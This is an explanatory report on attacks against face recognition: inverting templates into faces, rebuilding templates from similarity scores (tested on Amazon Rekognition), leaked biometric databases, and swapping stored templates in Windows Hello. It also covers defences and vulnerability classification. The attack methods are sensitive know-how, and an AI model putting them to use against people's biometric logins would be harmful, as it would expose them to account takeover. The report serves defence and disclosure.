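minimise Σ ( ‖*G*(*t*) − *x*‖² + *λ* · ‖*E*(*G*(*t*)) − *t*‖² )

The first term is small when the rebuilt picture looks like the photograph, and the second is small when the rebuilt picture's template matches the original template. The constant *λ* sets the balance between them. After training, the attacker can turn a template from a breached database into a face without having seen any picture of the person.

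Some inverters learn to generate the whole face from a template. Others use an existing face generator and learn only to convert the template into the generator's input. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a generator and adds estimates of facial attributes, because earlier methods made the eyes, nose and mouth too smooth.

LBFTI generates the face in layers. Separate small networks generate the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, and another generates the skin. A larger network then combines the layers and adds the hair and background. This network also receives the original template. When it did not receive the template, success on the hardest test with the main dataset fell from 95% to 14%, so the layers alone had lost much of the person's identity.

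Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the recognition model but not see inside it. However, they train with the second term of the formula, and reducing that term normally requires gradients from inside the model. Their results may therefore apply to an attacker with more access than the one they describe.

### Comparing success rates

A success rate for template inversion means little without the false match rate at which the researchers measured it. The table gives results from Shen and colleagues at a false match rate of one in 1,000. They computed the templates with ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, from photographs in LFW, a standard public collection of 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people. For the last column, they used a different model, ElasticFace, to make the comparison.

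| Inverter | Matches the photograph behind the template | Matches other photographs of the person | Matches other photographs, according to ElasticFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-StyleGAN3 | 99.8% | 69.8% | 35.4% |
| MSE-StyleGAN3 | 98.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| CLIP-FTI | 99.2% | 62.8% | 39.0% |
| LBFTI | 99.9% | 95.1% | 94.1% |

If an attacker sends the rebuilt face to the system the template came from, it only has to match the enrolled photograph, and faces rebuilt by all four methods almost always do. If he attacks another organisation where the victim is enrolled, the face has to match a different photograph and may also have to work against a different model. The last column is the closest to this second case, and LBFTI does far better there than the other three methods.

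LBFTI's lead partly reflects which methods it was compared with. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports that a 2024 inverter called DSCasConv matched 98.4% of other photographs at the same false match rate, compared with 95.1% for LBFTI. The two papers give the same figures for the three older methods in that test, so the results appear comparable. LBFTI did much worse on the AgeDB collection, where pictures of the same person may be many years apart. It matched about 33% of other photographs there, compared with 24% for the best of its three competitors.

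Allowing a higher false match rate can greatly increase an attack's measured success. CLIP-FTI's success against other photographs rises from 62.8% at a false match rate of one in 1,000 to 89.2% at one in 100. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts an inversion as successful if the similarity is at least about 0.11, the point at which false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The open models that Kim and colleagues measured needed a threshold of 0.14 to 0.19 for a false match rate of one in 100, and 0.52 to 0.55 for one in a million. Reaching 0.11 is therefore much easier than reaching the thresholds used for high-security verification.

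Success rates may not be comparable even at the same false match rate. Kim and colleagues list CLIP-FTI's success rate as 94.35% at a false match rate of one in 1,000, which matches neither the 99.2% nor the 62.8% in the table. Researchers also need to state which photograph they compared the reconstruction with and which model made the comparison.

A reconstructed face that a recognition system matches may not be recognisable to a person. Shen and colleagues designed LBFTI partly to pass human inspection, and 85% of participants in their survey judged its pictures more similar to the originals than the pictures from other methods. This result does not measure how often a guard would accept the pictures.

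### Templates from an unknown model

A thief may not know which model computed the stolen templates. This matters because templates have no standard format. Any recognition model can process a rebuilt picture, but a template's numbers are meaningful only within the model that produced them. Training methods also arrange templates differently. For example, some give every template the same magnitude, while others give larger magnitudes to templates from clearer photographs.

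In the *GMoE-FTI* experiments, templates were protected when they came from a different recognition model than the one the inverter was trained on. Four inverters trained on ArcFace templates were given templates from AdaFace. At a false match rate of one in 100, about 1% of the rebuilt faces matched, which is the rate expected for random strangers.

The team's own inverter contains five networks, each trained on templates from a different model. Another network estimates which of the five models' templates an unfamiliar template most resembles, and the inverter blends the five networks' outputs accordingly. On six kinds of template absent from its training, between 25% and 37% of the rebuilt faces matched the original photograph at a false match rate of one in 1,000. Only 15% to 17% matched other photographs of the same person.

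This flexibility made the inverter less accurate on familiar templates. Its reconstructions matched other photographs of the same person for only 57% of ArcFace templates, a lower rate than any of the specialised inverters achieved. Keeping the model secret therefore hinders a thief but does not make a stolen database safe. A thief who can later query the right model and collect its templates can train a specialised inverter.

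### Locating a template from its scores

An attacker who doesn't have an enrolled person's template may still be able to compare his own pictures with it and see the scores. When templates have length 1, the score for a probe *x* against the hidden template *y* is their inner product, *x* · *y*, so each score gives the attacker one equation about *y*.

Suppose the hidden template is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). A picture with the template (1, 0, 0) scores 0.6, which is the first number. A picture with the template (0, 1, 0) scores 0.48, which is the second. The attacker knows nothing about the third number, so he sets it to zero and estimates (0.6, 0.48, 0). The cosine similarity between his estimate and the hidden template is

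(0.6² + 0.48²) / √(0.6² + 0.48²) = √0.5904 ≈ 0.77

This would already pass at a threshold of 0.7. A third probe, (0, 0, 1), scores 0.64 and completes the template exactly.

The probes in this example are orthogonal, meaning that they are at right angles to one another, so no score repeats information from another. With *Q* such probes, each of length 1, the attacker's estimate is

*ŷ* = *s*₁*x*₁ + *s*₂*x*₂ + … + *s*_Q*x*_Q

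where *s*₁ is the score of the first probe, and so on. He then uses a template inverter to turn the estimate into a picture.

Recovering a 512-number template exactly would require 512 exact scores, but an attacker needs only enough similarity to pass the threshold. If faces were spread evenly in all directions, 100 orthogonal probes would typically give a similarity of √(100/512), or about 0.44. Real faces vary more in some directions than in others. Kim and colleagues could reach an average similarity of 0.64 under ideal conditions by choosing the 100 directions in which faces vary most.

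In practice, there are two more sources of error. The attacker doesn't know what templates the target system computes for his probes, so he has to estimate them with a surrogate model. This works because well-trained models largely agree on which faces are similar, but the agreement isn't exact. The inverter also loses some identity information when it generates the face.

Kim and colleagues measured these losses in an earlier method, *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (2024), by a partly overlapping team. With 100 probes against an open model, the method produced faces with an average similarity of 0.33 to their targets, and only about 0.2% passed at a false match rate of one in a million. Removing the mismatch between models raised the average to 0.46, and a perfect inverter would have raised it to 0.53. With the best choice of directions as well, the average was 0.64 and more than 97%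 passed.

They then reduced each error by choosing better probes, building an inverter that kept more of the template's information, and correcting for the mismatch between the surrogate and the target system. For the last of these, they had the target system compare the probes with one another. If two probes that are orthogonal in the surrogate score 0.1 in the target system, for example, the calculation can correct for that overlap.

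### The experiment on Amazon Rekognition

Kim and colleagues first estimated the cosine similarity from Rekognition's confidence score. They used 100 scores for each enrolled face, then submitted one rebuilt picture and recorded whether its confidence score passed 80 (Amazon's default threshold), 90, or 99 (the law-enforcement threshold). The table shows how much each change contributed on LFW.

| Version of the attack | Success at 80 | Success at 90 | Success at 99 |
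|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method, repeated by Kim's team | 21.1% | 9.3% | 0.3% |
| With the mismatch correction | 70.9% | 49.0% | 2.8% |
| With better probes | 99.6% | 97.4% | 46.7% |
| With both | 99.7% | 98.2% | 56.1% |
| With both and the new inverter | 99.9% | 99.8% | 92.8% |

The older method almost never succeeded at a threshold of 99, so a strict threshold would have looked like an adequate defence in 2024. The full attack did slightly better on two other collections, reaching 95.2% on CFP-FP and 96.9% on AgeDB at the same threshold. Training the inverter five times from different random starting points gave more than 90% on LFW every time, so the result did not depend on one lucky run.

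The Rekognition result is not directly comparable with the results on open models. The researchers set the threshold for open models to an estimated false match rate of one in a million, but Amazon does not publish the false match rate that corresponds to a confidence of 99.

| Open model | Threshold | 2024 method | New attack | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-KPRPE | 0.52 | 0.57% | 32.63% | 95.43% |
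| SphereFace-R | 0.55 | 20.50% | 84.93% | 96.53% |
| TopoFR | 0.52 | 24.13% | 89.27% | 97.23% |

ViT-KPRPE resisted the attack best. It also had the least in common with the surrogate, differing in design, training data and training method. The other two models use the same type of network as the surrogate, and their templates also lie closer to the directions that the probes covered.

The low figure for ViT-KPRPE may reflect how the researchers estimated the threshold. LFW has too few pairs of different people to measure a rate of one in a million, so they drew samples of 4,096 people from another collection and compared everyone within each sample. Each sample gives about 8.4 million comparisons, of which only about eight should score above the threshold. If a few people in the collection appear under two names, comparisons of their pictures could make up those eight and raise the threshold.

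The estimates show a suspicious jump. For ViT-KPRPE, the threshold rises by about 0.05 with each tenfold reduction in the false match rate, down to one in 100,000. In the final step it rises by 0.22, and the attack's success falls from 99.6% to 32.6%. Kim and colleagues also think their thresholds may be too strict, and the attack may be more effective against this model than the table suggests.

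An even stricter threshold would do little good if it rejected genuine users before it rejected rebuilt faces. On AgeDB, at a false match rate of one in a million, ViT-KPRPE accepted 32% of genuine pairs but 50% of the rebuilt faces, and TopoFR accepted 59% of genuine pairs and 93% of the rebuilt faces. The attacker has the advantage because he tries to match the enrolled photograph itself, whereas a genuine user presents a new picture, perhaps taken many years later.

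Kim and colleagues submitted image files directly to Amazon's comparison service, using faces they had enrolled themselves from research collections. They did not attack a bank, an airport or any other deployed system, and they do not mention notifying Amazon. They suggest that an attacker could use existing spoofing methods to present a rebuilt face at a real login, but they did not test this.

The rebuilt pictures barely resemble the people they match. A guard who compared one with the enrolled photograph would probably notice, and a stranger would learn little from it about the victim's appearance. The 92.8% is therefore a much better measure of the danger to the login than of the loss of privacy. An inverter based on a modern image generator produced sharper faces, but these did not look like the targets either, and only 53.9% of them passed at a threshold of 99.

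### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence against reconstruction from scores is to withhold them. If the bank's login answers only yes or no, the attacker gets no equations to solve. Kim and colleagues point out that developers and other insiders may still be able to see the scores. Some customers, such as police investigators who work from a ranked list of candidates, also need the scores.

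A system can round its scores as a compromise. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding confidence to the nearest 0.05 stopped the query-only version of model inversion from producing a recognisable face, and that with rounding to 0.1 it produced no image at all. The attack estimates a gradient from tiny differences between scores, and rounding removes those differences.

Reconstruction from scores uses the scores themselves, so rounding may work less well against it. In the example with three numbers, rounding to one decimal place changes the estimate to (0.6, 0.5, 0.6), whose similarity to the hidden template is still more than 0.99. With 100 probes and a template of 512 numbers, a typical score is about 0.06, so the same rounding would remove much more information. Kim and colleagues did not test rounding, and neither experiment tested an attacker who had adapted to it.

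Limiting queries can work if the limit is low enough. Against Rekognition, the attack's success rate at thresholds of 80 and 90 was close to 100% after 60 queries. At a threshold of 99, it stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose sharply. A strict threshold still helps because it forces the attacker to make more queries. A bank that locks face login after five failed attempts would stop the attack in its published form.

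The operator has to count attempts against each enrolled person rather than from each account. Looking for series of nearly identical pictures would not help, since orthogonal probes are as unlike one another as possible. However, if an attacker uses the same 100 pictures against every victim, the operator could look for that repetition.

The figure of 100 queries also leaves out the preparation. Comparing 100 probes with one another takes 4,950 comparisons, but an attacker has to do this only once for each target system. None of these comparisons involves a victim, so a limit on attempts against enrolled people would not affect them. Blocking the preparation would not be enough, because the better probes achieved 46.7% against Rekognition at 99 without the correction, and the correction made little difference on the open models.

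The attack relies on assumptions about how a model arranges its templates, so changing that arrangement can weaken the attack. Kim and colleagues tested two such defences at a false match rate of one in a million. One was UniformFace, a training method that spreads templates more evenly, so that 100 probes capture less of each template. The attack succeeded in 41.33% of cases against UniformFace, compared with 84.93% and 89.27% against the two open models with the same type of network.

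The other defence, proposed in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), is a model that stays accurate at a stricter threshold and whose similarity scores differ more from those of open models. The attack's success rate fell to 0.13%, which would be about four successes in a test of 3,000 faces. That rate is still 1,300 times what random strangers would achieve at this setting.

Kim and colleagues tested both defences with the same surrogate model they had used throughout. A determined attacker would look for a surrogate that more closely resembles the protected model, or try to train one. The fall to 0.13% therefore shows that the published attack depends on the surrogate resembling the protected model, but it does not show that the protected model would resist an attack designed for it.

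These measures do not protect a template that someone has already stolen, since the thief doesn't need scores. An operator can make the thief's work harder by not letting outsiders obtain templates from the model, because the thief could use them as examples to train an inverter. The operator can also store templates in a protected form. Fredrikson and colleagues saw no obvious way to protect a downloadable model against model inversion without making it less useful. A developer who trains on private photographs therefore takes a greater risk by publishing the model than by offering it as a service that gives limited answers.

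## Leaked databases and altered templates

An attacker who copies the operator's database gets every template at once, often with photographs and names, and doesn't have to search for a hidden template by submitting repeated queries and studying the scores. If he can also write to the database, he can change whom the system recognises and log in with his own face.

### What a thief gains

A stolen photograph is useful because any recognition model can process it and anyone can view it. A thief can print it, turn it into a deepfake or submit it to a face search service to identify the person. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher who looks for unsecured databases, told Information Security Buzz that a face differs from most personal data because it "is used as a search key".

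A thief can use a stolen template directly only with the model that computed it, but an inverter can often turn the template into a face that other systems accept. If two organisations use the same model, a thief with both databases can also find the people who appear in both, even if neither database contains names.

The link between a template and an identity may be just a customer number stored beside the template. A thief who steals both can tell whose face the template represents. An attacker who can change the link can attach his own template to a victim's account. The system then matches his face to his template and opens the victim's account. Neither the live-face check nor the matcher detects the attack, because the face is live and the match is correct.

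Enrolling again does not undo a theft the way changing a password does. If a customer enrols again with the same model, her new template will be close to the stolen one. Switching to a different model would make the stolen template useless for direct comparison, but the new model would probably still accept a stolen photograph of her.

Websites can also protect passwords by hashing them, a method that does not work for face templates. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can practically reverse, and compares it with the hash of whatever the user types. This works because the user types exactly the same password every time, but a person's templates vary from image to image, and even a tiny difference produces a completely different hash.

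### Three leaks compared

| | ClarityCheck, 2026 | BioStar 2, 2019 | Perceptics, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 9,042,977 image files | 27.8 million records, including over 1 million fingerprint records | About 184,000 image files, or 100,000 without duplicates |
| Data type | Photographs and screenshots | Fingerprint and face data, pictures, passwords, home addresses, door logs | Photographs of drivers and passengers |
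| Cause | Cloud storage with no password | Database open to the internet and largely unencrypted | Subcontractor copied the files to its own network, which a hacker then attacked |
| Finder | Jeremiah Fowler | Noam Rotem and Ran Locar, with vpnMentor | The border agency learned of it from a news article |
| Response | Company restricted access but denied that the data were "publicly exposed" | Company closed the access point six days after first contact and disputed the scale | Agency disabled USB connections, had the contract ended and checked other sites |

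ClarityCheck is a US-registered service that offers to identify the person in an uploaded photograph. The files Fowler found showed adults, teenagers and children, according to Biometric Update's *ClarityCheck's exposed biometric databases present major identity theft, fraud risk*. *9 millions de photos exposées* (Bada, 2026) reports that the storage address appeared in the website's code.

According to PetaPixel's *Nine Million Photos of People's Faces Discovered in Exposed Database*, the company said in its defence that nobody could reach the files without a specific address that search engines did not list. Such an address can work somewhat like a password if it stays secret, but the site's public code contained this one.

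Accounts conflict on how quickly the company acted. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* says the company quickly closed access to the files and quotes it thanking Fowler. Malwarebytes' *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service* (2026) says ClarityCheck left the files open despite Fowler's earlier alerts, until the magazine WIRED contacted it in July. Both could be true if the company acted quickly only after a later message, but neither account gives the dates needed to check this.

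Fowler found no sign of misuse. But he had no access logs and could not tell whether anyone else had downloaded the files, according to The Next Web's *A "private and secure" face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed*. The total counts files rather than people, and one person may appear in many of them.

A separate flaw in the service's lookup pages let anyone enter a name and find possible phone numbers and addresses. The reports did not directly connect these details to the exposed photographs, but a thief who had identified someone in the photographs by name could have used this flaw to look for that person's home.

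BioStar 2, made by the South Korean company Suprema, controls doors using face and fingerprint recognition. vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, reported in *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) that Rotem and Locar had read the system's database through an ordinary web browser. They found the database on 5 August 2019 and contacted Suprema two days later. Suprema ignored repeated emails, and its German office hung up on them. The company closed the access point on 13 August, after Rotem and Locar had reached its French office.

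Suprema and vpnMentor's researchers disagreed about how many people the leak affected. vpnMentor suggested that it could be tens of millions, because the product had 1.5 million installations. Suprema's president replied that the incident involved only a limited number of customers who used one online interface, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Biometric data exposed in Suprema BioStar 2 breach*. If he was right, the estimate should exclude most of the installations.

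In BBC News' *Biostar 2*, Rotem said that he and Locar had examined only hundreds of records, for ethical reasons, and had estimated from these that the database held over a million fingerprints. A small random sample can support such an estimate. If 100 records drawn at random all contain fingerprint data, at least 97% of the collection probably does too, because a lower share would produce that result less than one time in twenty. But the researchers converted only about half a dozen records into visible fingerprints. If only 61% of the records were usable, six out of six would still convert about one time in twenty.

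Suprema also said that nobody could rebuild a complete image of a fingerprint or face from its templates (Ingersoll, 2019, *Suprema Says Biometric Data Not at Risk, Contradicting Regulator*). The researchers had used Suprema's own software to convert fingerprint data into visible fingerprints, which is strong evidence against any claim that the templates were harmless. Belgium's regulator said that the leak had compromised fingerprints and identifying images of 2,000 staff at Adecco, an employment agency. Nobody reported a similar conversion test on the face data, and vpnMentor did not say how many face records there were.

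The Perceptics leak began with a trial by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which photographed people in moving vehicles at a Texas border crossing. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) investigated the leak in *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020). Staff from Perceptics, a subcontractor that supplied the cameras, copied travellers' pictures to an unencrypted drive during three maintenance visits between August 2018 and January 2019. According to an investigation by the main contractor, Unisys, they wanted to use the pictures to improve the system's performance.

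By May 2019, a hacker had attacked Perceptics' network and demanded 20 bitcoin. Perceptics refused to pay, and the hacker published more than 9,000 files. US Customs and Border Protection found 19 of the stolen pictures of travellers among the material online. None of the stolen pictures was linked to other personal data, which limits the harm, but someone could still identify the travellers by their faces.

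CBP accepted the inspector general's recommendations but denied that it had failed to protect the data. It blamed a subcontractor for ignoring its contract, according to Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020). Perceptics' chief executive told HSToday that his company had acted within its contracts. The inspector general found that none of the approved work orders allowed copying, but also that the agency had left a USB port open and had not encrypted the pictures. CBP disabled such ports after the leak, which could have stopped the copying if it had done so earlier.

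BioStar 2 was probably the most dangerous of these leaks for each person affected, because it combined biometrics with home addresses, passwords and the areas each employee could enter. The contents of a leak are not always clear. In June 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters published 45 gigabytes of data from Madison Square Garden Entertainment, including facial recognition records, according to The Next Web's *ShinyHunters published 45GB of Madison Square Garden data*. Have I Been Pwned's *Madison Square Garden Sports Data Breach*, an entry in a public catalogue of leaks, lists names and contact details but no face data. The two sources may describe different files, since they name different companies.

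### Changing the stored identity

vpnMentor warned that an intruder in BioStar 2 could replace an employee's fingerprints with his own, or create a new user with a face and fingerprints. The researchers did not report trying it on Suprema's customers. In 2025 Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald, of the German security company ERNW, demonstrated this kind of attack on Windows Hello for Business, the version of Microsoft's face login that companies use to give employees access to their networks. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security funded the work.

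When Windows recognises an employee's face, it unlocks a cryptographic key stored on the computer, and that key proves her identity to the company's servers. Windows encrypts its database of face templates, but it has to decrypt them whenever someone wants to log in, before anyone has supplied a secret, so everything needed for decryption must already be on the computer. An administrator of that computer can therefore read the database. According to Insinuator, ERNW's research blog, the administrator can also change it, because the check meant to reveal changes depends on the same protection.

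In their first demonstration, the researchers swapped the identities attached to two enrolled people's templates. The local administrator's face then opened the other user's network account, and her face opened his account. After presenting their work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, they described on Insinuator a version that doesn't require the attacker to be enrolled on the victim's machine. He can enrol his face on another computer and plant that template in her account.

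The attacker must already have administrator rights on a computer where the victim has enrolled. He can therefore do a great deal of damage to that computer without this attack, and people disagree about whether such an attack counts as a vulnerability. The attack gives him the victim's access to the company network, which may be much wider than his own. The published accounts give no success rate, but the attack changes stored data instead of trying to make a model misidentify a face, so it should depend little on lighting, pose or resemblance.

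Windows does not have this problem when an employee logs in with a PIN, because the PIN is a secret she supplies, which the system can use to protect the key. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* mentions moving the biometric data into the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, as a possible fix. The researchers think this would help little. The chip would have to release the data without a secret from the user, so an administrator could request it too.

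Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS) instead isolates the matching program in a small protected environment that the computer's processor runs beside ordinary Windows. An administrator working in ordinary Windows cannot read or change this environment's memory. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, supported sensors use a factory-installed certificate to set up a secure connection with the environment. If the face matches, the environment signals the TPM over another secure channel to allow use of the login key. Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs Enhanced Sign-in Security* adds that the face recognition algorithms run in protected memory.

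ESS blocks ERNW's attack, but not every computer supports ESS. Osswald said that computers without Intel chips may lack a secure camera. Microsoft announced in *New Windows 11 features strengthen security to address evolving cyberthreat landscape* (2024) that every Copilot+ computer would come with ESS. The strict hardware requirements also affect plug-in devices, although Microsoft has extended ESS to compatible external fingerprint readers, according to Petri's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-In Security Now Supports External Fingerprint Readers*.

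David and Osswald reported their findings to Microsoft but did not expect it to change the standard version, because ESS already offered a way to prevent the attack. In their view, the only full solution without isolation is a biometric cryptosystem, which uses the face itself to release the key. That would require Microsoft to redesign much of the login system.

### Template protection

The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 covers the protection of biometric information. It sets out three properties that a protected template should have:

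- Irreversibility: nobody can recover the original biometric data from the protected template.
- Unlinkability: nobody can tell whether protected templates from two databases belong to the same person.
- Renewability: an operator can cancel a protected template and issue a different one from the same face.

Renewability, the ability to replace the stored record, is the nearest equivalent to changing a password. It cannot make a stolen photograph harmless, so it would not have helped the people in ClarityCheck's files.

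Ratha and colleagues, who mapped the eight points of attack in 2001, also proposed distorting biometric data in a repeatable way before storing it. If someone steals the distorted data, the operator can change the distortion. One simple method is to apply the same secret rotation to every template, which leaves the angles between templates unchanged.

Suppose the rule turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (*z*, −*x*, *y*). The bank customer's enrolled template (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (0, −0.6, 0.8), and her login template (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (0, −0.8, 0.6). Their similarity is still 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the system loses no accuracy. After a theft, the bank switches to a rule that turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (*y*, *z*, −*x*), and her new protected template is (0.8, 0, −0.6). The stolen template's similarity to the new one is −0.48, so it no longer matches.

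A thief who also has the rule can reverse the rotation. If all customers share one rule, the thief may be able to calculate it from the original and protected templates of enough people. For templates of 512 numbers, 512 people are enough if none of their templates duplicates information from the others. An operator can give each customer a separate rule, but must then keep all those rules secret.

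A harsher method rotates the template and stores only whether each resulting number is positive or negative. Two templates separated by an angle *θ* then differ in about *θ*/180° of their signs, so the system can estimate the angle from that fraction. With 512 signs, the estimate is typically wrong by about three degrees near the threshold, so the system will reject some genuine users who would otherwise have just passed. If the rule leaks, a thief can estimate the original template by replacing each sign with 1 or −1 and reversing the rotation. If the rotated numbers roughly follow a bell curve, the similarity between this estimate and the original will be about √(2/π), or 0.80.

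Tests can also exaggerate the accuracy of transformed templates. If every user has a secret rule and the simulated impostors use the wrong one, even close lookalikes will score near zero. The rule then acts as a password, and the test measures little of the system's ability to compare faces. Early results for BioHashing, a method of this kind, looked almost perfect for this reason, but accuracy was much worse when the impostor had the victim's secret.

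**Encrypted comparison.** Ordinary encryption protects a stored template, but the system has to decrypt the template before comparing it. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Cosine similarity between templates scaled to length 1 requires only multiplication and addition, so the server can calculate an encrypted score that another machine decrypts. The score is almost the same as without encryption.

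The main drawback of comparing encrypted templates is that it takes longer. If one comparison took a hundredth of a second, a bank customer would not notice the delay. But a police search of a million templates would take almost three hours, unless the operator used many processors or a faster method that compares templates in groups.

A thief who steals only the server's database of encrypted templates learns nothing useful, but one who also gets the decryption key can read every template. The operator therefore needs to keep the key on a different machine, ideally under someone else's control. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that a popular form of homomorphic encryption for approximate numbers could reveal its key when decrypted results were shared. Encryption also does not stop reconstruction from scores, since an attacker who sees the decrypted scores still gets the equations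 he needs.

**Secure hardware.** A system can keep ordinary templates in an isolated part of a computer or phone, as ESS does. This has little effect on accuracy or speed. The owner has to buy suitable hardware and trust its maker, and the protection ends if someone breaks the isolation. In 2018, researchers used a processor flaw called Foreshadow to read data from SGX, Intel's isolated environment for sensitive programs. A face template held there would have been exposed in the same way, although the researchers did not target face recognition.

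| Method | What it protects | Cost | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed templates | Stolen database, while the rule stays secret | None for a pure rotation; some accuracy if the method discards information | Leaked rules allow exact or approximate recovery |
| Encrypted comparison | Database and server, while the key stays elsewhere | Much slower searches; almost no loss of accuracy | Stolen keys, flawed schemes, visible scores |
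| Secure hardware | Templates and matching on one device | Special hardware; little loss of accuracy or speed | Flaws in the isolation |

An attacker who has a protected template and everything needed to compare faces with it can also run photographs of strangers through the comparison until one matches. With enough photographs, a match is likely even if the false match rate is very low, as in a police search of a large gallery. A limit on login attempts does not help, because the attacker runs the comparisons on their own computer.

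Guessing also limits the security of biometric cryptosystems. A typical design combines a random key with the user's template, and a new picture releases the key if it is close enough to the template for error correction to remove the difference. Allowing larger differences helps genuine users but makes guessing easier. If one stranger in a million can release the key, the key is only about as hard to guess as a random 20-bit number (2²⁰ is about a million), whereas cryptographic keys commonly have at least 128 bits.

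### Deletion and short retention

Deletion protects photographs and templates equally, and doesn't rely on assumptions about keys or hardware. If a search service receives 10,000 pictures a day and deletes each after 14 days, a thief will find about 140,000, compared with 3.65 million if the service keeps them for a year. Fowler advises companies to keep as little biometric data as possible, delete what they no longer need and avoid storing raw face images.

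Files may be kept past their time limit even when a written policy requires their deletion. ClarityCheck's terms promised automatic deletion after 14 days, but Fowler found files with older timestamps, and the company did not address this in its statement. Perceptics had obtained 105,000 licence plate pictures with permission during earlier work with the border agency, but kept them longer than the one year allowed. They were still on its network when the hacker attacked. An operator can check that its policy is being followed by regularly searching for files past their limit, including on backups and contractors' machines.

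After the Perceptics leak, CBP examined its equipment at four airports and a test site. The devices at the three sites it checked most thoroughly stored no travellers' biometrics, so no one could have copied faces from them onto a drive. CBP could not have learned this from its contracts, because Perceptics' staff had completed their privacy training and signed the rules they later broke.

Deletion cannot protect data that the system still needs. A bank has to keep some reference for every customer who logs in by face, perhaps for decades. It can delete the enrolment photograph once it has computed the template, but customers will then have to enrol again if the bank switches to a model that cannot use the old templates. It can also store each template only on the customer's phone. A thief would then have to attack phones one at a time, but a customer who lost her phone would have to prove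 her identity some other way.

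## When a weakness counts as a vulnerability

Researchers and suppliers can agree on what a face recognition system did and still disagree about whether it has a vulnerability. The usual reference is CVE, the catalogue that lists the Face ID and Windows Hello flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. For a phone's face login, that policy is that only the owner's face should open the phone.

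An error is a wrong result, such as a false match. A design limit is something a product cannot do because of how it works. For example, a login that uses only infrared images cannot check the colour of a face. An incident is an event that harmed someone or could have done so, such as the theft of travellers' pictures from Perceptics. One flaw can involve several of these. A false match is an error, a resulting arrest is an incident, and if an attacker can produce false matches on purpose, the system may have a vulnerability. People also dispute whether an incident took place, as ClarityCheck did when it denied that its files were "publicly exposed".

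### What depends on the label

A supplier that accepts a report as a vulnerability usually gives it a CVE number and a severity score and starts work on a fix. Other organisations can then look up the number to find out whether they need the update. A supplier that calls the same behaviour a known limitation may close the report without doing any of this. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, guides suppliers on receiving reports and publishing advisories, but somebody first has to decide that a report describes a vulnerability.

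The supplier often decides whether a weakness in its own product counts as a vulnerability. Several hundred authorised organisations assign CVE numbers, and the one whose remit fits best, usually the supplier, gets the first opportunity. If the flaw is already public and this organisation refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide. If it is not yet public and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute. In unclear cases, the CVE Program tells organisations to assign a number so that people can discuss the issue, but a number does not oblige anyone to fix the flaw.

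Under the rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. One mask that passes a live-face check with a 5% miss rate would probably not qualify. The Red Bleed video passed Windows Hello's default check in all 1,320 attempts, which is much stronger evidence that the check was ineffective against that kind of fake.

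A physical attack counts only if the product has a feature, claim or policy that is supposed to stop it. Face logins qualify because their purpose is to keep out a person who is holding the device. Insecure default settings should count too, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes should not. Under the rules, a change in the outside world can also turn an old design into a vulnerability, as when faster computers make an encryption method insecure. Something similar happened to Windows Hello, which relied on infrared, when researchers built an infrared display.

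### Whether an error rate can be a vulnerability

Every face recognition system makes errors, and a supplier may argue that a known error rate is not a vulnerability:

1. A vulnerability is something that an attacker can exploit.
2. Random errors happen without an attacker.
3. Therefore random errors are not vulnerabilities.

The conclusion does not follow. An open window lets in rain, but a burglar can also climb through it. The argument needs a stronger premise that nobody can deliberately cause or exploit the errors.

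An identical twin can do so without any technical skill. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that UK police use to search custody photographs, happened to include a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other when both were enrolled, but it scored them against each other in the range typical of two pictures of one person. A login that accepts one twin would therefore probably accept the other, who could then open his brother's bank account.

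Raising the threshold would not help much with identical twins, because it would lock out the account's owner too. The problem is therefore a design limit, and the sensible response is to warn twins and offer them a PIN. It would be easier to call it a vulnerability if the supplier had claimed its product could tell twins apart. According to Grother, of NIST, identical twins make up 0.7% of the US population, so the problem is not negligible.

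An attacker can also look for a stranger who resembles the victim. At a false match rate of one in a million, comparing the victim with three million strangers gives about a 95% chance (1 − *e*⁻³) of finding at least one match, if the comparisons are independent. If the attacker runs a similar model on his own computer, limits on login attempts do not stop the search, but he still has to recruit the look-alike, who must then pass the real login. The false match results from a deliberate search rather than chance, but the software is still performing as specified. It would be hard to name a flaw for the supplier to fix, so this too is closer to a design limit than a vulnerability, unless the supplier promised protection against such a search.

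The attacker can also choose a victim from a group with a higher false match rate. Suppose a bank's average rate is one in a million, but the rate within one group is eight in a million. An attacker from that group who picks a victim from the same group has eight times the average chance of passing. He would also need to search only 375,000 group members, instead of three million people, for the same 95% chance of finding a look-alike. NIST measures false match rates on pairs of people of the same sex, age and ethnicity, which are closer to this attack than random pairs are.

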